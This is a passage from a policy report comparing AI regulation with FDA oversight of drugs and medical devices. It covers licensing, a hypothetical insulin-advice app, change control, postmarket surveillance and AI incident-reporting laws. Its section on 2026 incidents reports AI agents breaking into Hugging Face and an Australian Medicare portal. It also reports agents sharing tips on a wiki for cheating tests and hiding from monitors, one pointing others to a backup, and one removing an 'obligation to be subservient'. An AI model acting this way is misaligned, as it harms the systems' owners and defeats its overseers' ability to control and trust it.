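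Critics on the left have reached much the same view. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it warns about what secrecy permits, giving the hypothetical example of a White House that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. It calls on Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

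The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends fixing the order instead of replacing it. It mainly criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners.

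The FDA also sets and applies its own standards, so combining the two roles isn't a fatal flaw in itself. It is a bigger problem when the standard is secret. The research centres could check the NSA's technical work, and published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot. The centres would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but less independent of the government, which was in a legal fight with one of the two companies, because they work under contract to the Defense Department. The proposal also leaves the review voluntary.

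The administration defends its approach by saying that there is no licensing system, because companies choose whether to take part and when to release. That is harder to accept after June, when the government showed that it could take a model off the market if cooperation failed. The administration also prefers cooperation to regulation on principle, a position Vice President JD Vance defended on September 29, when the White House announced its accord with six AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation did give CAISI's testers access to GPT-5.6 within weeks, and Congress could hardly have set up an agency in that time.

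### The position in December 2026

The September accord moved the emphasis from government review to companies' own controls. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The deadline for hiring the auditors is December 31. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

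*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the August framework was still unpublished in mid-October. No federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, though members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June and can use them again by sending a letter.

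## Applications built on general-purpose models

A company that builds a medical device on a general-purpose model usually needs the FDA's permission to sell the device, while the model's developer does not need permission to sell the model. Applications are easier to review than general-purpose models because each has an intended use, a known kind of user and a setting. The Swedish mammography trial could give a clear answer because it tested one program doing one job, whereas nobody could run such a trial on everything that ChatGPT does.

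A hypothetical phone app advises adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin. Each morning it asks for their blood sugar and how they slept, then tells them whether to change the dose. Too little insulin does harm slowly, but too much can cause seizures or death within hours. A reviewer can therefore list the worst errors in advance, find suitable patients for a trial and choose an endpoint, such as average blood sugar over three months, with a limit on dangerous lows. The company wrote the app's screens, instructions and safety rules, but the conversation runs on a general-purpose model that the company rents from a large developer over the internet.

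### What makes software a medical device

The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared. Roughly, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so the insulin app is a device.

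In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from medical-device regulation, including some that helps doctors make decisions. FDA's current guidance on the decision-support exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must, among other things, support a professional's judgement without replacing it and let the professional check the reasons for a recommendation, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. A version of the app that showed a doctor the readings, the treatment guideline and a suggested dose might therefore not need FDA review. The patients' version would, because the exclusion covers only software for health professionals.

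Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that the agency had made this exclusion too narrow, and that companies would leave useful AI features out of medical-record software to avoid regulation. The 2026 guidance is somewhat looser. For insulin, though, the line between professionals and patients seems about right, because a doctor can ignore a strange suggestion that most patients wouldn't recognize as strange.

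FDA officials reported in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) that the agency had authorised almost 1,000 AI devices. Most are in Class II and reach the market through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The insulin app has a possible predicate, because the FDA has already cleared apps that calculate doses of long-acting insulin by fixed rules. The company would have to show that adding a language model raises no new safety questions.

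A general-purpose model is easier to get through FDA review if it does less. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model in a narrow role under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. If the insulin app also uses the model only for conversation and a formula to choose the dose, the 510(k) route may be open. If the model chooses the dose, the company would more likely need the De Novo route, or even full premarket approval.

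### Renting the main component

Many medical devices run on general-purpose software such as Windows or Linux, so the FDA has long had rules for using such software. Under its guidance on off-the-shelf software, a device maker is responsible for the safety of the whole device even though it doesn't control how the supplier works. The maker must identify the exact version of the software, explain what it does in the device, show how it was tested, list its known faults and prevent users from installing a different version. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA also recommends that the maker audit the supplier's development methods. If the supplier refuses and the danger remains high despite other safeguards, the software may be unsuitable for that device.

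IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, has a category called "software of unknown provenance." It covers ready-made software that wasn't developed for a medical device, and software without adequate development records. A rented general-purpose model usually fits both descriptions. The device maker must specify what the component has to do and check its published faults for any that could harm a patient.

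The maker of the insulin app would struggle with most of this. The model's developer may give it a version name but still change the filters around it. No list of known faults could be complete, because the model's faults are tendencies that depend on how people phrase their prompts. A start-up also has little chance of auditing one of the largest developers.

Isolation helps more, since the company could write ordinary code that blocks any dose above a set limit, whatever the model produces. But that code can't detect when the model has misinterpreted what the patient said. If someone writes "I was shaky and sweating at 3 a.m.", which are signs of low blood sugar, and the model records a bad night's sleep, the formula will get the wrong input and may calculate a dose that is well under the limit but still dangerous.

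Stein and Dunlop's proposal to approve a model once, and then again for each critical use, would move part of this work to someone better placed to do it. The first review could examine the training data, how easily users can override the model's instructions, and how the developer manages changes, most of which the app's maker can't see. The second review would still have to test whether the model recognises low blood sugar from a patient's own words, because a general approval wouldn't cover that. The first approval would apply only to the version the regulator had examined.

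The FDA has suggested a weaker arrangement based on its existing master files. A company that makes capsule shells can file its formula with the agency in confidence, and drug companies that use the shells can refer to the file without seeing it. A model developer could likewise file details of its model for device makers to refer to. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the model's design, the origin of its training data, known ways it fails, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe.

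Master files would protect trade secrets from competitors while letting a public body see them. But filing would be voluntary, and the FDA mentions developers' "limited incentive to disclose", according to Innolitics. Innolitics thinks a good file might attract customers, which may be true for a small developer that wants hospital business. A company with hundreds of millions of users probably won't open its records for the sake of a few device makers unless the FDA starts to refuse devices whose suppliers have filed nothing.

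Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. For the insulin app, this is a sound argument against holding the prescribing doctor responsible. It doesn't settle how the app's maker and the model's developer should divide the responsibility, and the maker has less information than the developer.

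### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments under docket FDA-2026-N-7874 until October 19. The document contains 26 questions and no rules. The FDA says it isn't draft guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the document discusses.

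The FDA starts from the premise that older testing methods may not work for generative AI. Those methods rely on a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, and for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the activity axis:

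- The software gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
- It directs the user to do something, such as seek emergency care.
- It acts under a professional's supervision.
- It acts on its own.

Software that acts is generally riskier than software that informs, but the second axis can outweigh the first. Software that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would pose less risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Innolitics reports that the FDA places advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high, although the software only provides information in both cases.

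The invented app therefore directs an action with severe consequences. Adding "talk to your doctor" to each message wouldn't lower its position, because the FDA wants to judge what the output leads people to do. It also wants to test whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general facts about insulin may end with an instruction. It would count both missed emergencies and false alarms, so an app that sent every worried patient to hospital would also do badly.

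All this is sensible, but the FDA hasn't explained how the grid relates to the three device classes, how much evidence each part of it requires, or when a generative AI function is a device at all, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the main business lobby, supports using the two axes to guide what evidence a maker needs, but doesn't want them to become a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design products around the categories. It also objects to treating software for patients as always riskier, though by its own reasoning an app that recommends an immediate change of medication without a professional's involvement is risky.

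The FDA borrows its approach to testing before sale from the way medicine assesses doctors, with an examination followed by supervised practice. The examination would consist of benchmarks in up to ten areas. The insulin app would have to recognise an emergency, stay within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, indicate uncertainty, calculate doses correctly and give consistent answers when patients phrase the same thing differently. The FDA would test the finished app, including its instructions and safety code, not just the rented model.

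The agency then wants confirmation in realistic conditions. The company could run the app on old patient messages, or let it work silently alongside real care and compare its advice with what doctors did. The company could also hire actors to play patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a full trial. If a question has no single right answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice".

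The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies that a system has general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the danger of assuming general ability is real. Bean and colleagues found that a model can do well on written cases and still be little help to the public, so a good examination result should not excuse a company from testing its app with patients. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on an FDA law blog, Lenz (2026) regards benchmarking and confirmation as new names for steps that device makers already take. Lenz thinks the FDA should have started with how a maker should specify acceptable performance when a product's outputs vary.

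### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and check for declining performance.

Innolitics argues for moving most of the regulatory burden to the period after sale. A trial before sale tests one fixed version on one group of patients, and it can bankrupt a small company before the product earns anything. Monitoring after sale can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has lobbied for this change since 2024, and its clients would benefit, but it is correct that a trial tests only one fixed version.

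The trouble is that monitoring finds a failure only after patients have met it. If clinicians read a random fraction *f* of the app's conversations, then for each piece of dangerous advice they see, patients will on average have received

1/f

pieces. Reading 0.5% of conversations gives 200, and the figure is the same whether dangerous advice is common or rare. Reading 10% brings it down to 10 but costs twenty times as much. For an app that recommends skin cream, 200 bad answers may be tolerable. For insulin they probably aren't. Software could read every conversation, and the FDA asks about that too, but someone would first have to show that the supervising software recognises the errors.

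The trade also weakens the FDA's position, because companies are slower to produce evidence once they can sell the product, as the unfulfilled drug commitments from 2008 showed. The agency could address this by granting permission that expires unless the company submits its monitoring results. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in older device guidance but has been reluctant to use it.

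Under a pilot programme called TEMPO, manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while they collect and share data on how their devices perform. The pilot covers certain digital health devices for chronic conditions, whether or not they use generative AI, and began taking statements of interest in January 2026. Devices must serve patients through ACCESS, a Medicare programme for managing chronic disease. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*, the FDA expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each clinical area and will screen out devices that could pose a serious risk. The agency had not specified how much evidence a company needs to be admitted.

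The insulin app would probably fail that screening, which seems right. The pilot may show whether companies deliver the data they promise, but it will provide little evidence about the devices for which the trade would be most dangerous.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association, the largest American doctors' organisation, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation (AMA), which is close to what the FDA already proposes. The association was more specific with lawmakers, asking them to make safety monitoring and adverse event reports compulsory and to clarify when AI tools are medical devices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*.

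### Uses that the maker never claimed

Once a drug or device is on the market, a doctor may use it for something the FDA hasn't approved. This off-label use is legal because the FDA regulates what companies sell and claim, while the states regulate how doctors practise. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that most of those uses had little or no scientific support. Still, a trained person chose the drug for a particular patient, and can lose their licence for choosing recklessly.

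A product's intended use determines what its maker must prove. Federal regulations base intended use on the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The app isn't a medical device if the maker offers it for general lighting, but it may be one if the maker promotes it for examining patients.

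Regulating products by their makers' claims works well for lamps, which don't give medical advice, but a general-purpose chatbot can do much of what a medical device does even if its maker makes no medical claims. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, and said that it didn't intend the service for diagnosis or treatment. The company also said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. Many of them presumably want a diagnosis and advice on treatment.

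A patient could type the same blood sugar reading into the hypothetical app and a general chatbot and get the same advice from the same underlying model. The app's maker would have spent months and a good deal of money on review, while the chatbot's developer would have written a disclaimer. This difference rewards companies for claiming less about a product, even when they know how people use it. Off-label prescribing involves a doctor, but a patient may inject insulin on a chatbot's advice without consulting anyone.

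The FDA could argue that a product's design shows its maker's intent, which would be easier to argue for a service that reads medical records than for a plain chatbot. But if frequent medical use were enough to make a product a device, search engines and textbooks would be devices too. The discussion paper doesn't settle this. The FDA's remark about "talk to your doctor" concerns software that is already a device, and Covington complains that the agency never explains when software becomes one.

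A narrower test would look at how the chatbot handles the requests that are most dangerous to get wrong. If a developer disclaims medical use, its chatbot should not give a named patient a new insulin dose. If it regularly does, regulators could reasonably ignore the disclaimer for that function and leave general health information alone. But refusals also hurt people, since a patient who can't reach a doctor may do better with fairly good advice than with none. Nobody has measured that balance well enough to write a broad rule.

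Innolitics advises device makers to restrict what users can enter and what the product can answer, so that nobody can use a cleared device as a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT. If an insulin app also discusses chest pain, the company has in practice added a use that the FDA never reviewed.

### When a changed device needs a new review

Clearing products because they resemble earlier ones lets the whole market change substantially over time, even if each product differs little from the last. In 2010 DePuy recalled a metal-on-metal hip implant after about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. The FDA had cleared it as similar to earlier devices, without a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg (2013) traced the chain of earlier devices behind that clearance through 95 devices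 and more than five decades.

Software generations are shorter. Suppose the first insulin app misses 5% of the conversations in which a patient has signs of dangerously low blood sugar, and the FDA lets each new app miss up to 10% more than its predicate. After ten generations the rate could be

5% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 13%

with every step within the rules. This is the worst case, since most makers try to improve, but a reviewer who compares each product only with the last one wouldn't notice it. Comparing each new app with the original as well would show the drift, at little extra cost if the FDA kept a common set of test conversations. The shared benchmarks in the discussion paper would make that possible.

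Changes to a device already on sale raise a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker must apply again if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance on software changes applies this rule according to risk. The insulin app's maker could correct a spelling mistake and just record the correction, but it would need a new clearance to alter how the app recognises low blood sugar.

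Makers of AI devices can avoid some repeat applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. Under guidance from FDA (2024), a plan describes the planned changes, sets out how they will be made and tested, and assesses their risks. If a later change stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests, the maker can introduce it without applying again. Covington reports that the first plans appeared around 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

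A plan for the insulin app might allow new languages, better speech recognition and retraining on more conversations. It couldn't allow the company to start advising children, because that would be a new use. Such a plan also works badly when the model's developer changes the model. Hall Render points out that app makers can't easily describe those changes in advance, and the FDA asks how they would detect them.

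The maker's best protection is a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. But frontier models last only 10 to 15 months, so the developer will eventually retire that version. The plan could then permit any replacement that passes the original benchmarks. The reliability of this check depends heavily on the size of the benchmark. Suppose the app normally gives dangerous advice in 2% of difficult test cases, and the maker rejects a new model if it fails at least 28 cases in 1,000. That rule would wrongly reject an equally good model about one time in twenty. If the new model's true rate were 3%, the rule would reject it only about two times in three. With 5,000 cases, a similar rule would almost always reject it.

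In 2024, Innolitics proposed repeating a test every night in case a cloud supplier changed the model without notice. This would catch a large change within a day. But five runs of the same 1,000 questions would still cover only 1,000 cases, not 5,000.

### When a changed model becomes a new model

A regulator can judge a change to a medical device by whether it affects safety in the device's intended use. A general-purpose model has no specific intended use, so someone has to decide when fine-tuning (further training) or adding a tool, such as a web browser or a connection to an insulin pump, makes it a new product.

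Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only the modification. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

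The insulin app's maker wouldn't come close. Suppose it switches to the largest Llama 3.1 model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of conversations about diabetes. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that takes

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰

operations. A third of Llama's training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, more than 50,000 times as much. To reach the limit, the company would need about 5.2 trillion tokens.

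| Change to the insulin app | FDA device rules | EU test for modified models |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake on a menu | The maker records it | No effect |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | New clearance, unless an approved change plan covers it | Far below a third, so the maker doesn't become a model provider |
| Replacing the rented model with its successor | The same, even if the supplier forced the change | The supplier already has a provider's duties |
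| Letting the model set the dose on an insulin pump | New review, because the app now acts instead of advising | No effect, because adding a tool takes no training |
| Offering the app to children | New review for the new use | No effect |

The European test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from duties they couldn't fulfil, but it is a poor measure of danger. Under this test, DeepSeek's V3 would have counted as the same model even if another company had given it the reasoning training that produced R1. A model stripped of its safeguards would also count as the same model.

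The EU AI Act's separate rules on high-risk systems fill much of the gap for applications. Once those rules apply, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose will count as the provider of a high-risk system, however little it trained the model. A medical app that already needs outside review under European device law will usually count as high-risk.

Neither rule does much about someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to help with cyberattacks and posts it online without claiming any purpose. The fine-tuning takes very little computing power, and there is no stated intended use to review. A test based on abilities would suit this case better. Under such a test, a modified model would count as new if it could do something dangerous that the original, with its safeguards on, could not. The developer of a frontier model could run the test whenever it added a tool or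 trained the model further. An anonymous person with a few rented chips won't run it, so the original developer of an open-weight model would have to try the likely modifications itself before deciding whether to publish the weights.

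## Reporting harm, monitoring use and recalling products

Some harms become known only after a product is widely used. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, about a third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. Withdrawals are rarer. *How safe are new drugs?* reports 22 among the 528 new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. Medical regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that the power to remove a drug makes its approval reversible in practice. A developer can withdraw an AI model in the same way only while it controls every copy.

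### Reports from doctors, patients and companies

Anyone in the United States can report a suspected side effect to the FDA through a programme called MedWatch. Doctors and patients do this by choice, but drug companies must report any serious, unexpected reaction within 15 days of hearing about it. Device makers usually have 30 days, or five working days if they need to act quickly to prevent serious harm. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same fault would probably kill or seriously injure someone next time. Device makers' reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

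Most side effects never get reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for side effects and checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% had not. The median was still 85% for specific serious reactions to specific drugs. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that earlier research had strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and think about reporting.

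The share of reactions that go unreported varies too much for a regulator to correct for it reliably. In the middle half of the studies, it ranged from 82% to 98%, so between 2% and 18% of reactions were reported. At those rates, sixty reports could represent anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 cases.

The public may also see only some of the reports that regulators receive. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let some device makers file summaries in a database closed to outsiders. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database, MAUDE, showed 84 reports, while the closed database had nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the arrangement in 2019.

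### How Vioxx stayed on sale

Voluntary reports work best for harms that are rare and distinctive. Thalidomide caused deformities so unusual that a few alert doctors could connect them with the drug. But Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common among the older people who take arthritis drugs, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect the drug.

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. The following year, a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen beneficial. At the time, the FDA had to negotiate label changes with Merck, and the label didn't mention the finding until April 2002. Merck kept selling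 the drug until September 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial showed the danger. The difference between the groups became clear only after about 18 months of treatment.

AI can cause both kinds of harm. When an agent breaks into a government computer, something has clearly gone wrong. But if a new chatbot gives slightly worse advice about medicines than the last one, or makes fraud slightly more common, no single case would look remarkable, because bad advice and fraud existed before. Only a comparison between groups could reveal the change.

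### Searching records and ordering studies

An FDA epidemiologist made that kind of comparison for Vioxx, using the records of 1.4 million patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group in California. The results came out weeks before Merck withdrew the drug. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to set up a permanent system for such studies, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient records, run the FDA's queries on their own computers, and send back mostly totals.

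The FDA can use Sentinel to check whether a surge of reports reflects a higher risk. After the agency approved the blood thinner Pradaxa in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. A search through a pilot version of Sentinel found no more bleeding among new users of Pradaxa than among new users of warfarin, the standard drug. Doctors may have been more likely to report a known side effect when the drug was new. But the comparison was rough, and a later study of Medicare patients found more bleeding in the gut with Pradaxa than with warfarin, though fewer strokes and deaths.

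A search of health records finds only what somebody has recorded, and it loses track of patients who change insurers. The length of follow-up matters for any harm that takes years to appear. The Sentinel Initiative's *Duration of Follow Up for New Molecular Entities* describes a January 2019 query to 17 data partners about how long they could follow new users of 49 drugs approved in 2008 and 2009.

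If existing records can't settle a question, the FDA can order a study. Before 2007 it could only ask for one (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). Companies promised studies to get their drugs approved but often never started them. FDA figures in the trade magazine MM+M (2008) show that 71% of the pending studies had not begun.

The 2007 law let the agency require studies and fine companies that didn't do them, but many studies were still late. The figure given earlier, 26 of 85 commitments fulfilled after five years, comes from Moore and Furberg's *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (2014), which covered drugs approved in 2008.

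A newer count looks much better. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, reported that companies had completed 76 of 88 trials attached to drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one covers only safety or efficacy trials, while the 2008 commitments included other kinds of study. Companies published results from 94% of the completed efficacy trials but only 75% of the safety trials.

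A drug can stay on sale for years after a trial fails to show that it works. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives the example of Makena, which the FDA approved in 2011 to prevent premature births, based on a surrogate endpoint. Results from the follow-up trial, released in 2019, showed no meaningful benefit, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023.

An AI regulator could order studies too, and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends giving it the power to make developers produce evidence. But a five-year study would outlast several generations of models. An order would need a deadline in months, and it would have to apply to the developer and its safeguards so that the duty passed to each new model.

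### Which AI incidents the law covers

In 2023, a committee that advised the White House on AI called for an adverse event reporting system like the FDA's. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that require some reports. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets California's rules, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises New York's. The EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". The EU deadlines below come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to help them comply with the Act.

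| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The same, though the main fines apply to those with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with "systemic risk" |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with the weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | Almost the same | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
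| How fast | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has happened; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

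Members of the public can file reports in California and will be able to in New York once its law takes effect, according to IRMI, an insurance education company. Article 73 of the EU Act will separately require companies that provide high-risk applications to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). That duty does not apply yet.

The definitions in the two American laws matter more than New York's short deadline, which has attracted the most attention. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage. A model that escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would count as a reportable incident only if it had also deceived the developer and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

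Device law is stricter because it also covers dangerous malfunctions that cause no harm. A pump that delivers ten times the right dose during a test on an empty bed has the same fault as one that kills a patient. An AI law could similarly require developers to report any failure that would probably cause serious harm if it happened again in worse circumstances. Under the European code, a developer reporting a serious incident must include any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses, but a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted near misses disclosed throughout the supply chain.

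### What came out in 2026, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents had reached more sites than OpenAI had described, and that some had left their queries and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. Anthropic had admitted to similar escapes by its models, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that incidents at both companies had gone further than the companies first said.

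Another group of OpenAI agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that independent researchers had counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, one agent told the others where to find a backup. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

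OpenAI then set up its own disclosure framework. In September, it published six cases and a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In one case, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI published four more cases in October. It rated two of those critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them. By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

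The best-documented case is a breach of an Australian government website, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On June 19, after failing to get private data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

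OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, on September 10, using an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month, he said investigators did not believe the agent had seen any personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). He also criticised OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

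OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell the victim. A reporting deadline can shorten only the 29 days, because it starts when the developer learns of the incident. If New York's 72-hour rule had covered this case, the report would have been due around August 15, still eight weeks after the break-in. Such deadlines also give developers a small reason not to look hard for incidents. Medical-device law deals with this problem partly by requiring manufacturers to investigate complaints and keep files on them, which inspectors can read. An AI law would need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

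The American transparency laws probably wouldn't have covered these cases anyway. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The agents on the wiki did share ways to hide from human monitors, which comes closest to the category of deception, but a developer could argue that this didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the laws wouldn't cover such events.

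The European rules go further. A signatory of the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and breaking into Hugging Face or a government portal looks like such a breach. The wiki incident is harder to classify, because anyone may edit the wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it fits neither the security category nor the serious-harm category. The European Commission said it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but did not say when. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolution, which is useful when early accounts are so incomplete.

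*Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027. If it includes few incidents, legislators could take that as good news, but the low number may only reflect how the law defines an incident.

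None of the reporting duties in the table requires the developer to tell the victim. Services Australia needed to know about the hole in its portal more urgently than any regulator did. A reporting law should also require developers to warn victims, and each government needs a contact address for these warnings that staff monitor at all hours.

### Why a count is not a rate

Nineteen published cases may be a lot or very few. A regulator trying to estimate how often a harm occurs needs three numbers:

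rate = reports ÷ (share of incidents reported × amount of use)

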